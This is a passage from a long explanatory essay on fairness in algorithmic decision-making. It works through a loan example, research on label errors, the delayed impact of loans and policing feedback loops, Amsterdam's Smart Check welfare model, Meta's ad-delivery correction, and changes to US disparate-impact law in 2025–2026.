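| Some defaulters in the advantaged group recorded as good payers | Hold | Usually fail | Hold |
| Scores that understate how creditworthy the disadvantaged group is | Usually fail | Usually fail | Usually fail |

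The loan example shows the reason for the top row. Suppose the 100 good payers whom the bank missed are a random sample of the 600 in B. Of the 500 it recorded correctly, 300 are in the high band. That is 60%, the same as the true share, so the false negative rate calculated from the records is correct. But the recorded defaulters now include 100 people who would repay, 60 of them in the high band. This raises the calculated false positive rate to 20%, when the true rate is 10%. Approval rates don't depend on the labels, so the error doesn't affect them.

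Much depends on whether the missing sixth is random. People who borrow from relatives and shopkeepers may well have low scores. If all 100 missing good payers were in the low band, the lender would appear from its records to approve 72% of B's good payers, when the true figure is 60%. False negative rates that looked equal across groups in the records would then actually differ.

A firm can also satisfy a fairness constraint while approving too few people from both groups. Liao and Naghizadeh show that this happens under the error in the top row, because the thresholds rise for both groups. They see one benefit, which is that the constraint can motivate the firm to fix bad data about B. Without it, those data affect only B, and a firm with few B customers has little reason to fix them.

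The results were tested on credit scores from FICO, an American scoring company, with the recorded repayment rates of Black borrowers artificially lowered. Without a fairness constraint, even a fairly small error would have led the lender to refuse every Black applicant. All the constraints prevented this. Approval rates and false negative rates stayed equal as the error grew, while the gap in false positive rates rose from less than 1 percentage point to about 4.

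In two other datasets, on income and German credit, a model with a fairness constraint was sometimes more accurate than one without it after some of the labels were changed. The constraint had kept the model from fitting the false labels too closely. A lender that measured accuracy against its own faulty records could miss this improvement and conclude that the constraint had made the model less accurate.

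These findings limit the economists' argument more than they contradict it, because Liao and Naghizadeh's firm never adjusts its predictions for the error, whereas Rambachan and colleagues would adjust them. A lender that knows the error can correct its predictions and then set whatever thresholds it likes. Knowing only the kind of error still helps it choose a constraint. Either way, the cause of a statistical bias matters to the remedy, because a wrong guess about the error produces wrong scores or thresholds.

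### How far cause and remedy come apart

Societal bias leaves more choice of remedy. Once its scores are accurate, a lender that knows discrimination caused the remaining 20 points still has to compare the effects of smaller instalments, a grant and a lower threshold to find out which would help group B most. The best remedy may not act on the cause itself, as when a hospital changes a label because of unequal access to doctors.

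People may also choose the cause with a remedy in mind. In *Getting Beyond 'Minimizing Harms' of Algorithmic Systems*, Johnson (2023) retells a case from the communications scholar Mike Ananny, who served on a task force at the University of Southern California. The university used software to watch students for signs of cheating during exams at home, and the task force found that the software had a higher error rate for students with darker skin. Ananny could place the fault in the data and models, in the expectation that every student had a quiet room, in teachers who trusted the software's warnings, or in a university that relied on large classes and little staff time. He argues that the choice affects who has a claim to fix the problem. If the fault is in the model, fixing it is the vendor's job, but if class sizes are at fault, students and staff can demand a say.

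The four explanations are compatible, and each suggests a different remedy: a better model, a quiet place to sit the exam, a human check of each warning, or smaller classes. The university could also stop using the software, which would end its false warnings whichever explanations are right, but the university would still need some way to deter cheating.

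## What happens when a model is adjusted for inequality it did not create

If the lender approves 60% of each group, it makes 200 extra loans in group B. The 120 borrowers who default will end up with worse credit records, and the 80 who repay will end up with better ones. The adjustment therefore changes the gap that prompted it, and the lender cannot tell from its old files by how much or in which direction.

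### Credit scores after the loan

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, built a simple model of this effect. A borrower who repays gains points on her credit score, and one who defaults loses points. For an applicant with a probability ρ of repaying, the expected change from getting the loan is

Δ = gain × ρ − loss × (1 − ρ).

The change in a group's average score is the sum of Δ over its borrowers, divided by the size of the whole group. In the basic model, people who are refused loans keep the same score.

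In their simulations, Liu and colleagues assumed that repaying adds 75 points and defaulting takes away 150. A loan then improves the expected score of anyone with more than a two-in-three chance of repaying. In the lender's high band, where 90% repay, a borrower gains 52.5 points on average. In the low band, where 40% repay, she loses 60. The lender's options would have these effects:

| Policy | Change in A's average score | Change in B's average score |
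|---|---|---|
| Corrected model (80% of A, 40% of B) | +42 | +21 |
| 60% of each group | +31.5 | +9 |
| 80% of each group | +42 | −3 |
| Better terms for B (80% of A, 60% of B) | +42 | +31.5 |

Approving 60% of each group leaves both groups with lower scores than using the corrected model does, and the gap between them grows slightly more. At 80%, B's average score falls below its starting level, which Liu and colleagues call active harm. As a lender approves more of a group, the group's average score first rises and then falls, and a fairness constraint can leave the group anywhere on that curve.

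A lender that only maximizes profit never causes active harm in this model, because Liu and colleagues assume that lenders need a higher chance of repayment to break even than borrowers do. In their example, the lender needs 70% and the borrower needs 67%. The assumption seems reasonable for ordinary loans, but it would fail for a company that earns its money from late fees.

Liu and colleagues also ran the model on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. They compared demographic parity with equality of opportunity, which requires equal approval rates among people who would repay. When the bank's loss on a default was four times its profit on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the Black group's average score, while equality of opportunity did not. When the loss was ten times the profit, neither constraint lowered the group's average score. But under some conditions, equality of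 opportunity leads a bank to lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would with no constraint, so it is not always the safer choice.

The repayment rates in this exercise are real, but the points gained and lost are assumptions. The model also omits what happens to people after a refusal, such as borrowing from a more expensive lender, though Liu and colleagues note that it could include these effects. In the example, the loan would be better for a low-band applicant's score only if a refusal lowered that score by more than 60 points.

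The effect of a fairness constraint depends on the source of the gap. Suppose the lender still used its uncorrected records and approved only 200 of the 400 B applicants who belong in the high band. B's average score would rise by 10.5 points instead of 21, and a rule requiring more loans to B could reach people who repay. Liu and colleagues proved that when a bank underestimates a group, fairness constraints help that group under a wider range of conditions. Their results therefore count against equalizing approvals across a real gap in repayment without first estimating the effect of the extra loans, but not against statistical remedies in general. They suggest instead choosing the threshold that raises the disadvantaged group's average score the most, within a limit on lost profit.

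### When the fairer policy pays off later

Other models give more encouraging results. Liu and colleagues cite one by Lily Hu and Yiling Chen in which demographic parity in a market for temporary jobs leads to a fair long-run outcome in the market for permanent ones. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) looked for the conditions under which a fairer policy is eventually better for the lender too.

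A lender that breaks even at a 70% chance of repayment expects to earn nothing from its first loan to an applicant with exactly that chance. But if she repays, her score rises and her next loan should be profitable, and if she defaults, the lender can refuse her next time. Lending slightly below the break-even point can therefore cost little now and bring in good customers later. Valdrighi and colleagues proved a result of this kind for policies that never lower either group's approval rate. If the lender also turns away members of the better-off group to make approvals more equal, it comes out ahead only if its gains from the disadvantaged group exceed its losses from turning those applicants away.

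This does not justify equal approval in the loan example, because nobody in group B is near 70%. A real lender would have applicants at every level, so a small adjustment might help even if a large one does harm.

Valdrighi and colleagues also found that a lender's results can improve because its customers are doing worse. People whose scores have collapsed are easy to predict, since almost all of them would default, and this improves the results of a lender that counts only mistaken predictions. A rise in accuracy after an adjustment is therefore poor evidence that the adjustment helped anyone. The paper also cites a 2024 result by Somerstep and colleagues, who showed that the effects of decisions can remove the conflict between common fairness measures. This is possible because the theorem establishing that conflict takes base rates as given, and decisions can change them.

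Computer scientists have tried to account for delayed effects in training. The algorithm in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) lets users set the highest acceptable probability that it returns a model that is unfair in the long term. According to *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, methods of this kind estimate delayed impact from data on what later happened to people.

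A lender has outcome data only for the people it approved. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) simulates a lender and applicants with credit scores from 1 to 10. In the simulation, fairness methods that ignored the missing outcomes failed to correct unfairness in the whole population. A new method that accounts for the missing outcomes was as fair as one that had access to them. None of these papers shows that a real group of borrowers became better off.

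### Patrols that produce their own evidence

Unlike a loan, which changes the borrower, a police patrol can change crime records without changing the amount of crime. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Danielle Ensign and colleagues modelled police who watch high-crime neighbourhoods more closely and so record more crime there.

In an invented example, two districts have the same amount of crime, and a patrol in either finds a crime on half its visits. Past records show 60 crimes in the north and 40 in the south, so the city divides its next 100 patrols in that proportion. The 60 northern patrols find 30 crimes and the 40 southern patrols find 20. The recorded totals are now 90 and 60, the same proportion as before. The forecast looks correct, so the original error stays in the records.

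If the north has slightly more crime, the error grows. Suppose northern patrols find a crime on 55% of visits. They record 33 crimes to the south's 20, and the north's share of all recorded crime rises from 60% to 60.8%. That share keeps rising with each round, and eventually the north gets nearly every patrol, although its crime rate is only a tenth higher.

Ensign and colleagues proposed a statistical repair in which the software discards some of the crimes that patrols discover, and discards more of them where police go more often. Including crimes that residents report slows the feedback loop but does not stop it without such a correction.

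In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran a published policing algorithm on drug-crime records from Oakland, California. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although survey data suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar rates. This was a simulation, so it does not show how Oakland's police would have acted on the algorithm's recommendations.

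The loop is a statistical bias, and correcting the records is the right response. But if segregation and poverty really have concentrated crime in the north, a corrected forecast will still lead to more patrols there. Loi and colleagues' objection to using such evidence for punishment would still apply.

### The college and the poor region

Most of these adjustments compare groups defined by race or sex. Tang, London and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, argue that researchers should also measure the conditions in which people live. They define a social determinant as a variable that meets three conditions:

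1. It describes a context, such as a neighbourhood or an institution, so everyone in that context has the same value.
2. Social forces, such as public investment, largely explain why it differs between contexts.
3. If it summarizes the people in a context, whoever drew the boundaries did not base them on those people's characteristics.

School funding per pupil in a postcode area counts as a social determinant. An applicant's race does not, because it belongs to the individual. The postcode itself does not count either, because it is only a label, and a government cannot improve it the way it can improve the area's schools. The share of Black residents in a postcode area counts, but the same share in a redlined district does not, because officials drew those districts by race. This last distinction is hard to apply, since the two shares could be almost identical for the same street and an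 auditor would learn much the same from either.

Tang and colleagues complain that researchers often discard information about where people live. For example, the Adult dataset, on which many fairness methods are tested, contains no addresses. Causal models of discrimination usually treat each person separately, so they leave out how higher incomes for some residents can change a neighbourhood for everyone in it.

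Tang and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imagined selective college that has applicants from a rich region and a poor one. Applicants from an underrepresented minority live disproportionately in the poor region. Applicants from the rich region are better prepared on average, but within each region race makes no difference to preparation. The college reserves a larger share of its places for minority applicants than their share of the applicant pool.

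Suppose there are 1,000 applicants, of whom 200 belong to the minority, and the college reserves 30 of its 100 places for them. It then admits 15% of minority applicants and 8.75% of the others, a ratio of 1.71. The theorem compares this ratio with the advantage of living in the rich region. A poor-region applicant from outside the minority will need a higher score than a rich-region minority applicant unless, at some score,

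share of rich-region applicants who reach it / share of poor-region applicants who reach it ≥ 1.71.

If 20% of rich-region applicants and 10% of poor-region applicants reach some score, the ratio is 2 and the college can avoid this result. Suppose better schools raise the poor region's share to 15%, and no other score gives a higher ratio. The ratio falls to 1.33, and the college can no longer avoid it. Tang and colleagues call this a paradox because the quota is more likely to create a new disadvantage as the old injustice shrinks.

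The paradox is less troubling than it sounds, because as the regions become more alike, living in the poor one is less of a handicap and the college has less reason to keep a large quota. If it reserved only 20 places, in line with the minority's share of applicants, the required ratio would be 1 and the condition would always hold. The condition also matters only if the college sets separate cut-offs for each region. With one cut-off per racial group, the other applicants would always face a higher cut-off under the larger quota, wherever they live.

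The argument also relies heavily on the assumption that race makes no difference within a region. If teachers in the rich region expect less of minority pupils, those pupils have a claim that the model leaves out. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they set such discrimination aside for simplicity. Their theorem counts against a quota that ignores where applicants live, but not against all statistical adjustment, since the college could reserve places for the poor region instead.

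### Incomes and breast screening

Tang and colleagues then looked for differences among people of the same race and sex. In 2023 census data from California, the median annual income of African American women was $38,000 in the least deprived areas, $23,800 in the middle ones and $18,800 in the most deprived. A fairness test that compared people only by race and sex would put all these women in one group.

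These figures show how much variation a racial average can hide, but they do not show that the areas caused the difference. Women with better-paid jobs may move to better-off places, and the deprivation index is itself based partly on residents' incomes.

The screening study used about 54,000 mammography records from 2012 to 2022, covering about 45,000 patients of OSF HealthCare, an American hospital group. White women in poor areas had their first screening more than three years later, on average, than white women in rich areas, and the difference in medians was nearly five years. The hospitals all used the same guideline, so different medical advice cannot explain the delay, but transport and access to doctors might.

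To estimate what earlier screening could achieve, Tang and colleagues simulated 100,000 people in each kind of area, using national cancer rates. They gave 10,000 screenings to the poor area and counted a case as an early detection if the first screening came no later than the onset of cancer. They counted about 1,367 early detections with the poor area's existing screening ages and about 1,461 with the rich area's, 7% more from the same number of screenings.

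The simulation assumes that women in poor areas would come for screening at the earlier ages, but getting them to come is the hard part. Tang and colleagues make no causal claim about the barriers to screening. A hospital could test whether transport is one by offering it free in some areas and not in others.

They also answer two objections. One is that a model could treat neighbourhood deprivation as another protected attribute and equalize its results across rich and poor areas. They reply that making a predictor work equally well everywhere is different from finding out which conditions put people at a disadvantage. This is true, but their own proposal of "Social Determinant Parity", which would compare outcomes across levels of deprivation, uses the same arithmetic as demographic parity and differs from it in what people do with the result.

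The other objection is that causal models already include neighbourhoods in the arrow from race to education. Tang and colleagues reply that such a model estimates what would happen if a person's race changed, but a government needs to know what would happen if the schools changed. Race also does not cause the pollution in a district, which affects everyone who lives there. This reply is stronger because it identifies something a government could act on. The study of Wisconsin's schools supports it, since facts about schools and districts were enough to identify many of the pupils at risk.

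### Amsterdam builds a fair model

Amsterdam tried to correct a welfare model and tested it on real applicants. When a resident applies for benefits, a caseworker decides whether to send the application to an investigator, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would take over the caseworker's first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find a larger share of faulty applications and reduce bias.

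The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. They gave it 15 facts about each applicant, including assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out sex, nationality and, after some debate, age. But the training files covered only people the city had chosen to investigate. More than half of them were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The city also admitted that the label depended partly on the judgment of whoever applied it.

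Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the code and had the city run further tests. The first version of the model produced these results:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

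The second row suggests bias against Dutch applicants, and the other rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants. The figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the others in these data were labelled as deserving investigation. With base rates that far apart, the measures were bound to conflict, as they did for COMPAS. The city chose the measure in the third row as its standard because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

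It then tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people of non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people of Western nationality, and men 14% more often than women. Caseworkers had the opposite tendency, and wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often.

The developers responded by reweighting the training data by nationality, and this gap in wrongful flags almost disappeared. The city stated in the Dutch Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost every sensitive characteristic. But Lighthouse Reports found that the gap on the measure in the table's second row had grown. The gap between parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked, had also grown.

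### The pilot and its end

In 2023 the city used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 new applications. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly better than the old process at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

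The city's own account, on openresearch.amsterdam, is more favorable to the model. It reports that Smart Check appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The two accounts disagree about performance but may be closer on bias, since a pilot of this size cannot measure bias precisely. For example, if the model had wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, the rate for women would be about 22% higher. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time, even if the model treated both sexes alike.

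In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be sure of preventing discrimination. The city council agreed the following April. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

Some of the failure had an ordinary statistical cause. Lighthouse Reports thinks that the city set the threshold for flagging too low, a mistake it could easily have corrected. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. A correction based on past investigations may not have suited the people who applied in 2023. The project manager wanted about another year of testing, and a larger trial might have produced an acceptable model.

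The pilot is therefore evidence against relying on a correction that has passed a test only on old data. It doesn't show that reweighting fails in general, or settle whether the city should have used any such model. The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, had called for an end to the project in March 2022. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Equal error rates would not have addressed that objection. Hans de Zwart, who advised the city and opposed the model, asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied.

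The bias also continued after the pilot ended, because the city returned to its caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that going back to them was also a decision.

### Meta balances its audiences

Meta's correction to housing advertisements lasted longer. When an advertiser asks Facebook to show an advertisement to a broad audience, Meta's software chooses who in that audience sees it, favouring people it predicts will respond, for instance by clicking. If one group responds less often to advertisements for homes, perhaps because landlords have long turned its members away, the software will show that group fewer of them. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged that this process introduced bias by sex and race, and Meta settled the case in June 2022. Meta launched its Variance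 Reduction System for housing advertisements in the United States in January 2023 and planned to extend it to job and credit advertisements later that year, according to *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Meta, 2023).

The system compares the people who see an advertisement with everyone eligible to see it. Its measure is

variance = ½ × the sum, over groups, of |share of eligible audience − share of actual audience|,

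where both shares count impressions, meaning the number of times a screen shows an advertisement. If men and women each make up half the eligible audience but men receive only 40% of the impressions, the variance is 10%. The system then raises or lowers the advertiser's bids for particular users to bring the shares closer together. Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes.

The settlement's targets included a racial variance of no more than 10% for 81% of housing advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions. Guidehouse, the outside reviewer, confirmed in its first report that Meta had exceeded the targets, but it relied on aggregated figures that Meta supplied. Court oversight of the system was due to run until June 2026, according to Next TV's *Meta's Targeted Ad System Now Under Court Oversight*.

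Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system from outside. They bought pairs of identical advertisements and declared one of each pair to be for housing, which switched the correction on. In all 18 comparisons by race, the variance was above 10% without the correction and below 10% with it. Most of the advertisements were already nearly balanced by sex.

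The researchers could not see Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so they estimated them by averaging the results of the corrected advertisements. This makes the correction look somewhat more exact than the researchers could prove. But the change was large. The audience for a hair product advertisement was 60–65% Black without the correction and 43–44% Black with it.

When the researchers declared the same advertisement as a job or credit ad, its audience was still 55–60% Black. Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, without the targets it had to meet for housing ads.

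On average, corrected advertisements reached 9.82% fewer people and cost 12.02% more per person reached. In four of the six comparisons for the hair product, both groups saw the advertisement less. Critics of fairness constraints call this levelling down, because it narrows a gap without helping anyone.

The settlement's terms would have allowed worse outcomes. Because the targets count impressions, Meta could show an advertisement once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman, and record perfect balance. The targets also give every advertisement above the minimum size the same weight, so Meta could exempt the largest ones. Using political advertisements as a stand-in, Imana and colleagues calculated that exempting the largest 19% would leave 79% of impressions uncorrected. They did not find that Meta had exploited either gap.

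### The same budget, better spent

Imana and colleagues then tried a simpler method. They divided a $20 budget equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and ran a separate campaign for each. In most of the 36 comparisons with Meta's system, more people in each group saw the advertisement for the same money.

This is a clear success for a statistical remedy, at least on a small scale. The new label for the health-care algorithm and the repaired face-analysis programs also worked, but they corrected errors. Splitting the budget does not depend on Meta's predictions about who will click being wrong. It changes what the money buys, and its success shows that levelling down resulted from Meta's design and was not an unavoidable consequence of balancing an audience.

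Few advertisers could split their budgets by race themselves, since most don't know the race of the people they want to reach. The settlement also bars Meta from offering housing advertisers any option to target by protected characteristics, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Meta would have to do it for them, using the estimates of race it already makes.

The evidence from Meta therefore counts against one design and one set of targets, but it supports using a correction for this problem. The correction's benefits to home-seekers remain unknown, because Guidehouse checked impressions and Imana and colleagues measured reach and cost, but neither tracked whether people who saw an advertisement got a home.

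## Who is responsible for repair, and what the law requires

Meta's settlement required it to correct gaps that other people may have helped cause. The lender faces a similar demand. It can find group B's missing repayments, but if employers' discrimination explains the other 20 points, the lender could reasonably ask why it is responsible for closing that gap.

### Fault and control

People usually assign responsibility by asking who caused the harm, an approach Lin and Chen call the liability model. Under this model, a person is responsible if she had enough control over the harmful action and knew what she was doing, and others may then blame or punish her.

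The model suits the statistical account. Suppose an analyst tells the bank that its records miss 100 good payers in group B. The bank now knows about the error and can correct it, so it is responsible for the good payers it refuses if it keeps the old score.

Responsibility is less clear for the period before the analyst's report. A credit bureau left the repayments out of its files, a software company trained a model on those files, and the bank bought the model. Each might say that it did its own job properly, so even a plain error can leave nobody clearly liable. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Engineers may also be unable to explain a complex model's outputs, which makes it harder to show that they knew about a fault.

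Under the liability model, the bank is not responsible for the other 20 points if employers caused them. It would bear some responsibility if it had itself denied mortgages to B's parents.

### The social connection model

Iris Marion Young kept the liability model for individual wrongdoing but thought it worked badly for structural injustice. She developed an alternative, the social connection model, in response to campaigns against garment sweatshops. A shopper who buys a cheap shirt made in a sweatshop has broken no rule but helps to keep the system going. Under Young's model, everyone whose actions help to reproduce an unjust structure shares responsibility for reforming it. She separated this responsibility, which concerns what people should do next, from blame. People can meet it only by acting together, because no one can reform a structure alone.

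Lin and Chen apply this to AI bias and conclude that nearly everyone is responsible, from chief executives and engineers to people who use the services. But their shares of responsibility are unequal. Young proposed that people consider their power, privilege, interest in change and ability to act as a group. A bank has the power to change its loan terms, and it could join other banks in recording informal repayments. Members of group B have the strongest interest in change, and they know which savings clubs keep good accounts.

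Developers also have choices that ordinary citizens lack. Lin and Chen describe a project by Emma Pierson and colleagues on knee arthritis, which causes more pain among Black and poorer patients than doctors' readings of their X-rays can explain. Pierson's team trained a model on X-rays from a diverse group of patients, using patients' reported pain as the label instead of doctors' readings. The model explained much more of the gap in pain than those readings did. The standard guidelines, based mostly on white British patients, had missed signs of disease that were visible in the images. Although the developers had not caused that failure, they were well placed to correct it.

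Martha Nussbaum rejects the separation of responsibility from blame in Young's model, and it does seem odd that nobody would be entitled to blame a bank that ignored its responsibility for 20 years. Mattias Gunnemyr questions what counts as a connection to an injustice, and Anne Schwenkenbecher finds the idea of shared responsibility too unspecific. Schwenkenbecher's objection matters most for the bank, because it could pay for one evening class on saving and claim to have contributed, and nothing in the model shows that this contribution would be too small.

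### How much of the gap is the bank's to close?

The loan example suggests a partial answer. Smaller instalments would close half of the 20-point gap, and the bank is better placed than anyone else to offer them because it sets its own terms. If the smaller instalments pay for themselves, the bank has little excuse for refusing.

If they do not, someone has to pay for a benefit that the bank's shareholders will not receive. The bank can deliver the terms, but that does not mean it should bear the whole cost, especially if the employers who discriminated pay nothing. A public subsidy would spread the cost over many of the people whom Young holds responsible. The other 10 points depend on wages, savings and jobs, over which one lender has little influence. Narayanan would leave the division of such costs to democratic politics, and legislatures and courts have already settled some of it.

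### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American discrimination law rests on two main theories. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, as when a loan officer demands a higher score from Black applicants. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. A plaintiff who claims disparate impact does not have to prove intent.

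The Supreme Court first recognized disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required diplomas and test scores for its better jobs. Black workers met these requirements less often because they had attended inferior segregated schools. Although the schools explained the gap, the Court held the requirements unlawful because the company had not shown that they were related to the work.

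Employment cases have traditionally had three steps, which Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, a Courthouse News report, summarizes:

1. The plaintiff shows that a specific policy caused a significant disparity.
2. The employer shows that the policy serves a legitimate business purpose.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

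Suppose the same steps applied to the lender, and A and B are racial groups. With its uncorrected records, the lender approves 80% of A and 20% of B. It can answer that its score predicts repayment. But a rejected applicant has a strong case because she can point to the corrected model, which approves 40% of B and earns €40,000 more, before subtracting the cost of finding the missing records.

Once the lender adopts the corrected model, her case is much weaker. Approving 60% of each group would cost the lender €100,000 in profit, so a court would probably not accept it as an alternative that serves the same purpose. Smaller instalments might qualify as such an alternative if they covered their own cost.

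The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares disparate impact to demographic parity, but the two are similar only in that they start with effects, as the systemic account does. Disparate impact law then allows gaps that a business cannot avoid without giving up a legitimate aim. Disparate treatment law requires even less of the lender, which can leave the whole 20-point gap in place if it ignores race.

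### When a correction looks like discrimination

Solon Barocas, who studies the ethics of machine learning, has warned that people would contest some fairness corrections as affirmative action, the practice of preferring members of disadvantaged groups. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), he and Andrew Selbst cautioned that changing a model's results after training would be legally and politically contentious.

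Some remedies carry much more legal risk than others. Tracing missing repayments for every applicant is less risky because it gives nobody a preference. Lowering the threshold for group B is riskier because two people with the same score would get different decisions on account of their race. Algorithmic reparation carries the most risk because it makes group membership a primary variable. The legal risk has grown since 2023, when the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions.

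Disparate impact law can push a company to narrow a gap in outcomes between groups, while disparate treatment law forbids the most direct way of doing so. Opponents of disparate impact law have made this conflict their main argument.

### The federal retreat

In April 2025 President Trump signed *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". It told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority and to review those already under way. The order argues that this liability creates an almost insurmountable presumption of discrimination, and so all but forces businesses into "racial balancing".

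The first part of that argument is exaggerated, since the lender with the corrected model has a good defence. The second part is more plausible, because a company that fears an expensive lawsuit may find it cheaper to adjust its numbers than to prove that its score works.

An executive order cannot repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and private plaintiffs can still sue. But the agencies have gone a long way in the order's direction:

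- In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending, removed disparate impact from its rules on credit discrimination. The change took effect on 21 July, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*.
- In June the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel called the hiring guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) unconstitutional. The EEOC has since sent a proposal to rescind decades-old hiring guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.
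- In July the EEOC voted to propose that employers no longer report the make-up of their workforces, as Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports* describes. Those reports help outsiders to notice a disparity.
- In August the Federal Trade Commission also gave up disparate-impact cases, according to Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.
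- In October the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records, Colvin (2026) reported in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*.

The Office of Legal Counsel, in an opinion that does not bind the courts, would keep disparate impact in a narrower form. As Knappenberger reports, employers would need to show only that a practice is rational or helpful for a valid purpose. Plaintiffs would have to prove that the practice itself, rather than outside factors, caused the disparity, and identify an alternative that works equally well. The office thinks the law should reach only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. In lending, this reading would excuse the 20 points as the result of outside factors, and it might also excuse the recording error because nobody intended it.

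### What an American lender may do

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) bases its change on the wording of the 1974 credit law. Employment law forbids acts that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status, and housing law forbids making a home "otherwise unavailable", so both refer to consequences. The credit law forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other traits, wording that the CFPB reads as covering only disparate treatment.

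Opponents pointed to a 1976 Senate report stating that courts were free to consider the effects of a lender's practices. They also cited a section of the housing law that does not mention effects but that the Supreme Court has applied to disparate impact. The CFPB replied that neighbouring sections of the housing law refer to effects, and that nothing in the credit law does. Two federal appeals courts have interpreted the credit law to cover disparate impact, and two have assumed that it does without deciding. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the question.

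Fair housing groups had sued over the rule by early June, RISMedia (2026) reported. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed another suit on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the organizations representing them. Mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the housing law whatever happens to these suits.

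For a commercial bank making ordinary personal loans, with A and B as racial groups, the CFPB's rule has roughly these consequences:

| Remedy | Position under the rule |
|---|---|
| Trace unrecorded repayments for every applicant | Permitted |
| Use race as a variable in the score | Barred |
| Lower the threshold for B | Barred |
| Reweight the training data by race | Risky |
| Offer smaller instalments to anyone they would help | Permitted |
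| Run a loan programme for B only | Barred |
| Run a programme for people whose past lenders do not report to credit bureaus | Permitted on conditions |

Reweighting is risky because a challenger could argue that the bank designed the score to favour B, even if the finished score does not contain race. The rule forbids using neutral criteria as proxies if the lender intends them to advantage or disadvantage people by protected attribute, so the bank's reasons matter. If it adds rent records because they predict repayment, it should be safe, but an email describing the same records as a way to approve more Black applicants could be used against it.

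The last two rows concern special purpose credit programmes, which let lenders serve people whom their normal standards exclude. Until 2026 a commercial lender could limit such a programme to one race or sex in some circumstances. The new rule ends that option and requires evidence that participants would otherwise get no such credit. But it gives borrowing from lenders that do not report to credit bureaus as an example of why people might need a programme. The 100 good payers whom the bank's records missed fit that example, so the bank still has a lawful way to reach them. The rule offers much less to someone who is poor because employers discriminated against her parents.

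### States that moved the other way

New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate-impact rule in December 2025, covering employment, housing and home lending. In September 2026 the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it, as Romero (2026) reports in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*. The lenders object that a challenger can rely on national or census figures instead of data on a lender's own applicants, and need not show that a gap is statistically meaningful. In home lending, the business must also prove that no less discriminatory alternative exists. The lenders argue that race-conscious decisions are the surest protection against such claims, and that federal law forbids those decisions. No judge had ruled on the suit when Romero wrote.

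Their lawyers at the Pacific Legal Foundation call this a "double-bind". Lenders can escape part of it by correcting their records, which in the loan example doubled B's approval rate without using race in decisions. The bind is harder to escape for the gap that remains. Proving that no better alternative exists is hard, since someone can always propose another model, and a lender might secretly aim for equal numbers instead of trying to prove it. Much will depend on how strictly New Jersey applies that burden. The rule's advantage is that it gives lenders a reason to look for avoidable errors.

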